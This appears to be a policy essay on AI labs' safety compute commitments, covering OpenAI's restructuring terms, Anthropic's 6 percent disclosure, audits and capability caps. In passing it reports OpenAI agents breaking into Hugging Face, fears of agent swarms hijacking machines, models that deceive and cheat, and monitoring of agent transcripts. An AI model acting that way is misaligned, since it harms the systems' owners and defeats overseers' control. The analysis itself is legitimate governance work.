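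Clause 13 comes closest. It obliges the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever staff, models, research and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle this could be worth more than a fixed percentage, since the board could ask for more as OpenAI grew, and could perhaps ask for compute to test models independently. But the board has to make the request, and nearly all its members also sit on the company's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

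Not For Private Gain went through 20 of the commitments in September 2026 and rated OpenAI's compliance with each:

| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| To be determined | 2 |

Clause 13 is one of three clauses rated "potentially noncompliant." The contract that implements it is not public, and the reviewers found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Another is the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions, which the reviewers doubt is being met after the Hugging Face incident. The third is the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The two undecided items, the extra nonprofit-only director and the first annual report, were not yet due.

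The reviewers criticize the deal, but their ratings are fairly restrained, and they credit OpenAI where they can. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and met no resistance. Taylor testified at the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

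The ratings also show that a promise is harder to check when it has no number in it. Eight of the 20 are "presumed compliant," mostly because nothing public suggests a breach. If clause 13 had guaranteed the Safety and Security Committee at least 20 full-time staff, the reviewers could have asked for a headcount. Instead, they ask OpenAI to put specific numbers in its annual report so that outsiders can track the support over time.

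### What happened to xAI

OpenAI's reorganization left its AI business in one company. By contrast, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. xAI had no known safety resource target, but the merger shows how one would have been affected.

Suppose xAI had promised 10 percent of "the company's research budget," and that it spent $6 billion a year on AI research while SpaceX spent $3 billion on rockets and satellites. (Both figures are invented.) Before the merger, xAI would have owed $600 million a year. Afterward, "the company" could mean all of SpaceX, which would raise the amount to $900 million, or a business that no longer exists separately, in which case SpaceX might argue that it owes nothing. Even the larger amount might not help AI safety much, because a rocket company does plenty of safety engineering, and SpaceX could count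 work on launch failures toward the promise unless it specified AI.

A base measured in compute would also have changed. Epoch AI's estimate for SpaceXAI, the new name for xAI's operation, probably included Colossus 1. If it did, renting that data center to Anthropic would reduce a 10 percent share of SpaceXAI's compute in use from about 62,000 H100-equivalents to 32,000, before counting any new machines. Because the companies have merged, SpaceX can also choose what it charges its AI unit for chips. Charging cost instead of market rates could shrink a base measured in dollars even if the unit used the same amount of compute.

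A merger can also strengthen a target. A young AI company might be unable to pay a fixed sum in a bad year. A parent that earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet is more likely to be able to pay it, provided the parent takes over the obligation.

### Drafting for a merger

Three kinds of clause would prevent most of this. A successor clause binds whoever takes over the company or its models. A clause that names the business unit ties a percentage to the AI operation rather than the whole group. A clause requiring payment in advance moves the money out of the company's reach before any reorganization. How much each clause helps depends on the form of the target.

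| Form of target | What a merger can do | Most useful drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each year's budget | Swap the base for a larger or smaller one | Name the AI unit, and count all compute used for its models at market prices, whichever subsidiary pays |
| Share of capacity on a start date | Leave nobody who admits owing it | Write down the number of chips or chip-hours at signing, and bind any successor |
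| Fixed sum | Cancel the payments still to come | Pay in advance to an outside trustee |
| Ratio to a training run | Move the run to another subsidiary | Bind any company in the group that trains the model |
| Greater of a sum and a share | Any of the above | Pay the minimum in advance, and name the unit for the share |

The California agreement already uses some of this drafting. The duty to put safety first extends to "any successor committee" of the Safety and Security Committee. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval for a merger or a sale of material assets, and it cannot end the contract for free resources without the nonprofit's consent. The agreement contains no numerical target, but these terms would protect one fairly well. The approval rights depend on the nonprofit keeping a special class of shares, which its board may give up. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to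 confirm that the rights will survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

The $25 billion commitment, by contrast, has a number but none of these clauses. The Foundation could fix much of that by itself by transferring shares worth, say, $5 billion to an independent trust for AI safety research, with a minimum annual payout and trustees who hold no position at OpenAI. The trust would lose money if OpenAI's shares fell before it could sell them, and the Foundation could no longer move the money to a better cause. But a later board could not quietly shift the money to health, and a future owner of OpenAI could not take it back.

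Paying in advance works less well for compute. A company can prepay for chip-hours at an outside cloud provider, but chips age, and a safety team often needs the company's newest models as well as machines to run them on. Even if an outside trustee holds the team's money, only the company can let the team study a model before release. A safety team inside a lab would therefore get more from a percentage tied to the AI unit, with a successor clause, than from a prepaid block of chip-hours.

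## Anthropic's disclosure that safety work used 6 percent of its research compute

OpenAI has still not published how much compute it has counted toward its 2023 pledge. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a measurement showing that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute from July 13 to July 20. Anthropic did not set this share as a target, so a lower share next year would not break a promise. But no other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable figure, and it gives a rough idea of how far one lab is from the numbers that campaigners have proposed.

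A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic said it measures compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company also discussed how a slowdown might use such figures, for example by reserving compute for safety work or limiting the share available to AI research agents (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*).

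### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives three measurements, which cover how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that perform it, and how the company divides its compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). To measure automation, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, and its model Claude studied how much of each task AI did. By August, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic also reported that a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for closer review, and that about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

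The compute measurement covers only one week in July. It also includes a 12 percent figure for AI-led research, which the two news reports explain differently. According to IT之家, safety work used about 12 percent of the compute within AI-led research. EconoTimes instead reports that AI-led research used about 12 percent of all research compute.

If IT之家 is right, safety's share of compute was twice as high in AI-led research as in research overall, perhaps because safety teams had handed more of their work to agents. In that case, AI-led research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, since 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent total for safety. On EconoTimes' reading, AI-led research used twice as much compute as safety did, and the 12 percent doesn't measure how much of it was for safety. Both outlets report the 6 percent figure, and although IT之家's account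 is more detailed, that doesn't establish which reading of the 12 percent is correct.

### What counted as safety

Anthropic called the 6 percent a conservative estimate. The figure excluded work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute used to run Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes regular audited disclosures of compute, puts such classifiers in a separate category.

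Leaving out the mixed work makes the figure harder to inflate. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends a strict definition that would count some harmless work as capability research rather than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's method is similarly strict, at least for work it recognizes as mixed.

The 6 percent may leave out a lot of useful work. Training a model to follow its instructions more faithfully, for example, could make it both safer and easier to sell. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute such work uses. It would have to use another 27 percent of the company's research compute for the total to reach one-third, the share of research funding that Bengio and colleagues wanted to go to safety.

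Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the compute share does not measure its overall safety effort. This is reasonable, since reading 50 transcripts a week takes a person's time and almost no compute. But a company that gave its safety teams too little compute could offer the same explanation, and OpenAI's Superalignment researchers lacked the compute to run some of their experiments.

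Publishing a staff share next to the compute share would help distinguish the two cases. If safety researchers made up 20 percent of a lab's research staff and used 6 percent of its research compute, each would have about a quarter as much compute as a colleague working on something else. Outsiders could then ask whether safety work needed so much less.

### A share of research and a share of everything

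The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so safety work's share of all Anthropic's compute must be smaller. Gan calculates from the company's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending was for something other than serving paying customers. If all of that was AI research, safety work used 6 percent of 73 percent, or 4.4 percent of the total.

That estimate could be too high or too low. The 73 percent is a minimum, so research may have taken more. But some of the compute that doesn't serve paying customers may go to free users, or to employees who use Claude for ordinary office work, rather than to AI research. Epoch AI estimated that research took only about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. The table applies a range of research shares to the $9.86 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

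| Research as a share of total compute | Safety as a share of total compute | Safety compute in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) | 3.6% | $355 million |
| 73% (Gan's minimum, if all of it was research) | 4.4% | $432 million |
| 85% (a higher guess) | 5.1% | $503 million |
| 100% (the upper limit) | 6.0% | $592 million |

A range of 3.5 to 5 percent seems reasonable for safety research as Anthropic defines it. The calculation mixes a share of machine time in one week with shares of spending over much longer periods, so it can't support a more precise estimate. The dollar amounts also depend on the July week being typical of the quarter.

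The base matters even more for how the figure would change in a slowdown. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, and they could shift a long way without any new safety work. A lab might use 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for other research. If it halved the other research and used the freed chips to serve customers, safety's share of research compute would rise from 6 percent to 11.3 percent, although the safety team would have the same chips as before. Safety's share of total compute wouldn't change. If the lab gave the freed chips to the safety team instead, safety's share of research compute would rise to 53 percent.

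A share of research compute therefore measures the balance between safety and capability research, which is what many supporters of a slowdown care about. It is a poor measure of whether safety researchers have gained compute. To show that, a lab would have to publish safety work's share of total compute or, better, the number of chip-hours it used.

### One week in July

A single week can't show a trend and may not be typical. According to Gan, Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, so the shares can change quickly. Suppose safety work uses 6,000 chips and other research uses 94,000. If a training run takes another 40,000 chips from customers, the safety share of research compute falls from 6 percent to 4.3 percent until the run ends, even though safety work still uses 6,000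 chips. A large safety experiment could temporarily raise the share.

A company that chooses which week to report could choose a flattering one. There is no sign that Anthropic did, but publishing on a fixed schedule would remove the doubt. Dean and Larsen suggest every two weeks, and Anthropic hopes to keep releasing the data. Its automation figures, for two dates six months apart, show how fast conditions inside the company can change. Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it, and the safety share could also have changed a great deal in that time.

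A fall in the share won't necessarily mean that safety research is shrinking. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If that continues and research remains the same fraction of the total, spending on safety compute would double over a year even if the safety share fell from 6 percent to 3 percent. It would decline only if the share fell below 1.5 percent.

On the 4.4 percent estimate, Anthropic's safety research used about as much compute in the third quarter of 2026, measured in dollars, as the whole company did in all of 2023. Even if all of the 2023 compute had gone to safety, average quarterly spending on safety compute would since have grown about fourfold, while its share of the total fell from 100 percent to about 4 percent.

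### Who could check the figure

Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organizations in the company. Their access to internal processes, systems and data would be comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Besides verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, they would monitor measurements such as the compute shares.

Such evaluators could compare the total with the company's cloud contracts and bills. To check the labels, they would need a record of every large job, with its owner, chip-hours and purpose, and would then have to examine a sample. The sample would need to include work outside the "safety" category, because that work uses so much more compute that small errors there can matter more than large errors in the safety category. If a fifth of the compute labeled "safety" was for something else, the 6 percent would drop to 4.8 percent.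 But if a company moved 3 percent of its other research compute into the safety category, its reported share would rise from 6 percent to 8.8 percent.

A different kind of inspection, which the evaluator METR carried out from August to October 2026, shows how outside access to Anthropic has worked so far. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to an online summary by Globaia, METR saw internal data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) simplified this to development being around twice as fast as a year earlier.

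METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. A lab could therefore hold safety at 6 percent of its research compute for a year while research using the other 94 percent began to progress twice as fast. AI may be helping safety researchers just as much, but the compute share doesn't measure that.

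The published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

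This is much better than no access, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but nobody outside the two organizations can examine it.

METR has at least shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

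The fall assessment examined the speed of research and did not check the 6 percent figure. Still, to rule out faster growth in training compute, METR presumably had to see some information about how much compute Anthropic was using. Evaluators with similar access could probably check the safety share too. Anthropic would also have less reason to redact in that case, since knowing that safety took 6 percent of research compute tells a rival very little about how to build a better model. The individual jobs might have to stay secret, but the evaluators could publish the share and a margin of error.

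If embedded evaluators put the share at 3 percent instead of 6, their figure would be non-public information about Anthropic. Under an agreement that let the company redact anything non-public, Anthropic could block publication of the figure unless the agreement treated it as a conclusion. The agreement would therefore need to state in advance that evaluators may publish a corrected figure.

### What other developers disclose

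The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. None of its 37 indicators measures the share of compute, budget or staff devoted to safety. The closest are one on technical safety research and one on support for outside safety research, both in the "existential safety" category, which concerns risks to humanity's survival.

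| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the institute's survey received the five highest scores, partly because taking part is one of the indicators and answers give reviewers more to credit. The survey included nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams, so it could be a convenient place to ask every developer what share of its compute goes to safety. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, more than three months before Anthropic published its figure.

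The grades and the compute share measure different things. Anthropic ranked first overall but got a D+ for existential safety. A company could raise the share of its compute that goes to safety to 20 percent and still get a D+ if reviewers thought the research was unlikely to prevent a disaster. At xAI, where the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, even a headcount would be informative.

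The most recent disclosures from the leading labs concern capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI published a curve of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic responded with its own curve on December 4. The company's chief science officer remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that "labs rarely share this kind of data." This suggests that one lab's disclosure can prompt another's, although no competitor appears to have responded to Anthropic's 6 percent figure by publishing its own.

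### Counting publications

When companies don't provide figures, outsiders can count their publications instead. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to 2025. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

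The share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. Most surprisingly, Finke found a "very robust downwards trend" at Anthropic and concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023. If the compute share had followed the same path, the 6 percent in July 2026 would be the lowest point in a long decline.

The count is weak evidence for that. Finke said it accurately measured something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. He also noted that Anthropic's safety research might have held steady while its product teams published more. A commenter pointed out that the count missed a separate alignment blog, the only place where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear. Finke agreed that a second version should include that blog.

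Another commenter pointed out that the leading labs publish little of the research that improves their best models, a problem that a better search would not fix. Counting publications can therefore make safety's share of research look far larger than it is. If safety is 6 percent of a lab's research projects, and the lab publishes 80 percent of its safety projects and 10 percent of the others, safety will make up 34 percent of its publications. Anyone counting them would think the lab had met the one-third target.

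## The AI Futures Project's minimum shares for safety and cap on capability research

Counting publications can mislead because labs choose which projects to publish. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a plan with one option that would remove that choice for part of each lab's compute. US companies would have to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and outputs they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. In November, Dean and Larsen, two of the people behind that plan, proposed another, centered on a cap on capability research and an audited public account of how all the compute is used.

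### Minimums for customers and for safety

The AI Futures Project offers 70 and 25 percent as examples, and it had worked on the ideas behind them for less than a week. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Under those shares, $6.9 billion would have gone to serving customers, $2.5 billion to published safety research and $493 million to everything else. Anthropic's safety research probably uses about 4 percent of its total compute (6 percent of its research compute), so a 25 percent minimum would increase it roughly sixfold.

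The two minimums, 70 and 25 percent, leave only 5 percent for "everything else". Some of a lab's machines are always switched off, broken or waiting for installation, and Dean and Larsen put this idle capacity at 7 percent in their example. The minimums therefore work only as shares of the compute in use.

Most of the slowdown in development would come from the minimum for customers. The group's simplest option is a temporary pause on improving models, which a government could enforce by raising that minimum to 100 percent. Lowering it to 70 percent would let a little research resume. The government would then adjust the minimums based on how capable the models were becoming. It could measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

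### Publishing instead of judging

Under the August proposal, regulators would not have to tell safety research from capability research, which they would struggle to do. An auditor would check only whether the company had published, with limited exceptions, the code and outputs from the compute it counted toward the 25 percent. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would have to publish the method, which would let competitors use it, so the company would have little reason to try. If it tried anyway, outside researchers could see what it had done.

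Publishing results also partly addresses the complaint that compute targets measure effort rather than results, because outsiders could read the work and judge its quality. OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have been far easier to assess if it had included a commitment to publish, even without a figure for the compute OpenAI had secured.

But publication doesn't ensure that the work is useful, and a company could fill its quota with large, dull experiments. Some good safety research is also unsafe to publish, such as a new way to get past a model's safeguards. The rule would need exceptions for such cases, and someone would have to decide what qualifies, so it reduces the need for judgment but doesn't remove it. If the incentive fails and a company makes a capability discovery with its "safety" compute, publication would give that discovery to every lab at once, which might speed up AI development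 more than if the company had kept it secret.

### From a log of jobs to a public figure

The November proposal again relies on judging what each piece of work is for, but is meant to make those judgments easier to check. Dean and Larsen call the system verified compute allocation disclosures.

Dean and Larsen's proposal starts by having each company log every job on its chips in a database, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also records the code and data. For work that serves customers, it records the model and whether the company later trains on the exchange, and it includes the transcript unless the customer's contract bars the company from keeping one.

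The entries for AI agents matter most, since agents now start many jobs themselves. The entry for each research job identifies the agent that launched it and any further jobs or agents that the job launched, so an auditor could trace work back to its origin. Dean and Larsen count inference as capability research if it serves capability research, as when an agent writes code for the next model.

The company then converts chip-hours to one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. One training job in the sample log uses 96,000 GB200-hours, or about 240,000 H100-hours at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Skipping this step could badly distort the shares. If a lab runs capability research on 100,000 GB200s and serves customers with 250,000 H100s, capability research uses 29 percent of the chips but half of the computing power.

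AI models and people then classify the work together. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The category includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and training more capable models. Another job in the sample log runs evaluations and training environments for 12,400 hours. Such a job could test a model for dangerous behavior or help improve the next model. If it does both, the company has to count it as capability research. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use the other category to make large capability gains.

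The company also estimates its idle capacity, which includes spare machines on standby, downtime and new racks that have not started work. A cap set as a share of all chips is looser when more of them are idle. If 69 percent of a company's chips are running, as Epoch AI estimated for Google, a cap of 20 percent of all its chips lets it use 29 percent of the running ones for capability research.

The public report would contain the resulting shares, the conversion rates, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category really belonged in it, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 percent of the time, though a reader would still have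 to recognize it from the description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports in documents where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then moving to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive liable for the figures would have good reason to check them internally before publication.

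Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) divides this into confirming that the compute the auditor can see follows the stated allocation and confirming that there is no other compute. Dean and Larsen accept that companies under pressure could misclassify work or hide compute, but believe additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

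Lifland considers the audit more essential than the publication, because nearly every plan for slowing AI development depends on knowing how the chips are being used. For example, a rule against using a new model for research fails if the company can run the model on machines that nobody monitors. Publication also lets competitors trust a company that says it has slowed down.

### The example allocation

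To illustrate the cap, Dean and Larsen show one company's compute before and after it moves most of its capability research to other uses.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Models that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100 percent. Dean and Larsen also count as capability work the customer exchanges that the company later trains on, which brings the capability total to 66 percent before and 20 percent after.

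Every share of compute except capability research and idle capacity grows by the same factor, about 2.7. Customers therefore get 32 of the 45 percentage points taken from capability research, while other research gets 7. Other research is then 11 percent of the total, still less than half of the 25 percent that the August proposal would reserve for published safety work.

The change looks much larger as a share of research compute alone. Before the cap, the company uses 6 percent of its research compute for work outside capabilities, about what Anthropic reported for safety in July. Afterward it uses 37 percent, which would satisfy the researchers who asked for one-third if all of it were safety research. The drop in total research compute alone would have raised the share to 17 percent, with no added compute for work outside capabilities.

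A lab that has been turning customers away can offset some of the rule's cost by selling them much of the compute it takes from research, at least in the short run. It can also spend that revenue on more chips, which would allow it to do more capability research under a percentage cap.

### What happens when total compute triples

A minimum for safety does not by itself stop a growing company from expanding its capability research. The same lab has 100 units of compute and uses 66 for capability work and 4 for other research. If it must use 25 percent for safety, and all 21 extra units come out of capability work, capability work falls to 45 units. If the lab has three times as much compute a year later, 45 percent of it is 135 units, about twice what the lab used for capability work before the rule. The slowdown is even smaller if some of the extra safety compute comes from serving customers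 instead. Gan uses an economic model to compare taking compute from capability work with taking it from customers.

The table shows how capability work at this lab would change under several rules if total compute triples every year and the lab uses as much as each rule allows.

| Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Time to return to 66 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (66%) | 66 | 198 | 594 | – |
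| Safety minimum of 25% | 45 | 135 | 405 | 4 months |
| Cap of 20% | 20 | 60 | 180 | 13 months |
| Cap of 15% | 15 | 45 | 135 | 16 months |
| The 5% left by the August minimums | 5 | 15 | 45 | 28 months |
| Fixed ceiling of 20 units | 20 | 20 | 20 | Never |

A percentage cap cuts capability research sharply once, and then lets it grow as fast as the company does. Under the 20 percent cap, the lab uses almost as much compute for capability research after one year as it did before the cap, and nearly three times as much after two. To hold capability research at 20 units of compute, a regulator would have to lower the cap to 6.7 percent after one year and 2.2 percent after two.

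As a lab's compute grows each year, a fixed amount for safety becomes a smaller share of the total, and a fixed cap on capability research becomes stricter. Someone who wants both more safety work and slower progress might reasonably ask for a safety minimum set as a percentage and a capability cap set in chip-hours. However, a fixed cap would put much more pressure on auditors as the gap widened between the compute a lab had and what it was allowed to use for capability research.

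### A delay of about a year

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that progress accelerates sharply. The estimate assumes that companies adopt the cap within weeks of its publication and obey it. Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any one detail of their proposal.

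The arithmetic above gives a similar figure. If a lab's compute triples every year and it would otherwise use 66 percent of it for capability work, a 15 percent cap loses it about 16 months of growth. A lab that would otherwise use half loses 13 months. This comparison counts only research compute, but a lab also makes progress through better ideas, whose effects build up over time.

Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement.

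### How much progress depends on compute

The delay from a cap depends on what a lab can achieve with fewer chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. In that model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The model rules out software improving itself without more hardware, and the paper acknowledges that people contest this.

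Another model gives compute less weight. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this relationship, which comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Cutting compute from 66 units to 15 while labor stays the same would roughly halve the speed of software progress. But much of a lab's research labor now comes from AI agents, which run on the same chips. If labor fell in proportion to compute, progress would be 4.4 times slower. The effect is probably between the two, and should move toward the larger slowdown as agents do more of the work.

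Tadepalli applies the model to METR's finding that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so some of the speedup should come from the extra chips. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speedup to AI itself and concludes that the result supports rules that restrict research compute.

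*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. Barnett, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 36 innovations that developers used to train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each, he estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers had.

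Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 at 35 percent utilization could perform in about 32 hours. Barnett found that about half the innovations would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

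Barnett tested absolute caps far below what a percentage cap would impose on a large lab. Fifteen percent of the compute that Anthropic was probably using at the end of 2025 is about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than 20,000 times his eight chips. A lab under a 15 percent cap could still have tried any one of the 36 ideas, but it could not have tried as many at once or trained as large a model with the ones that worked.

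Barnett's method tends to miss those same costs. He counted the experiments reported in the paper introducing each innovation, so he left out failed attempts and much of the later large-scale testing. He also had no data on the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. His figures show that a good idea can be cheap to demonstrate, though finding it may have taken many expensive failed experiments.

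Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the requirement also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues to 2028, the typical innovation would need 10²⁴ operations, and Barnett thinks caps near that level might slow progress. But he also cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed ceiling on compute would slow progress without stopping it, since a lab held to the table's 20 units could do work in year one that would have taken 60 units at the start.

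### Amodei's argument for slowing down

The chief executive of Anthropic, which would have to obey such a cap, now agrees that funding safety is not enough. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI risks, but that dealing with them fully takes "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement."

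Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

Amodei's case depends on time as much as money. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous AI might behave. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers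 can learn a great deal from them.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a safety minimum alone. A bigger budget lets a team run more experiments at once, but some work has to happen in sequence, such as finding a flaw, designing a fix, training a model with it and watching for new problems. If the lab releases a much stronger model every few months, the team may have to start again before it finishes. A slowdown with no increase in safety work gives the team more time but leaves it just as small, and Amodei's argument depends on companies using that time well.

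In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. None of the five, as he names them, is a minimum for safety spending. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable."

For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the idea but estimated that its effects would be modest. The table compares his estimates with the estimate for the 15 percent cap.

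| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | About a year, to the intelligence explosion |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

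The figures use different milestones and all come from people who favor compute caps, so small differences mean little, but the gap between a year and a few days is too large to dismiss for those reasons. In the model, delaying a training run by six weeks achieves little because the rest of the research continues, and the lab uses all the better methods it found in the meantime when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the resulting delay.

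A company could adopt both a cap and a waiting period. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and think the best policy, ignoring politics, would combine the two. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more lasting benefits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the premise of Amodei's plan that careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. On that view, neither a bigger safety budget nor a modest delay would be enough.

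### Competition with China

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) responds to the usual objection to any cap, that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones held back. It argues that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this matters more than the US lead of a few months in research. If China used half of its compute for research, the US could match that with under 6 percent of its own and have 17 times as much as China left for running AI across its economy and armed forces.

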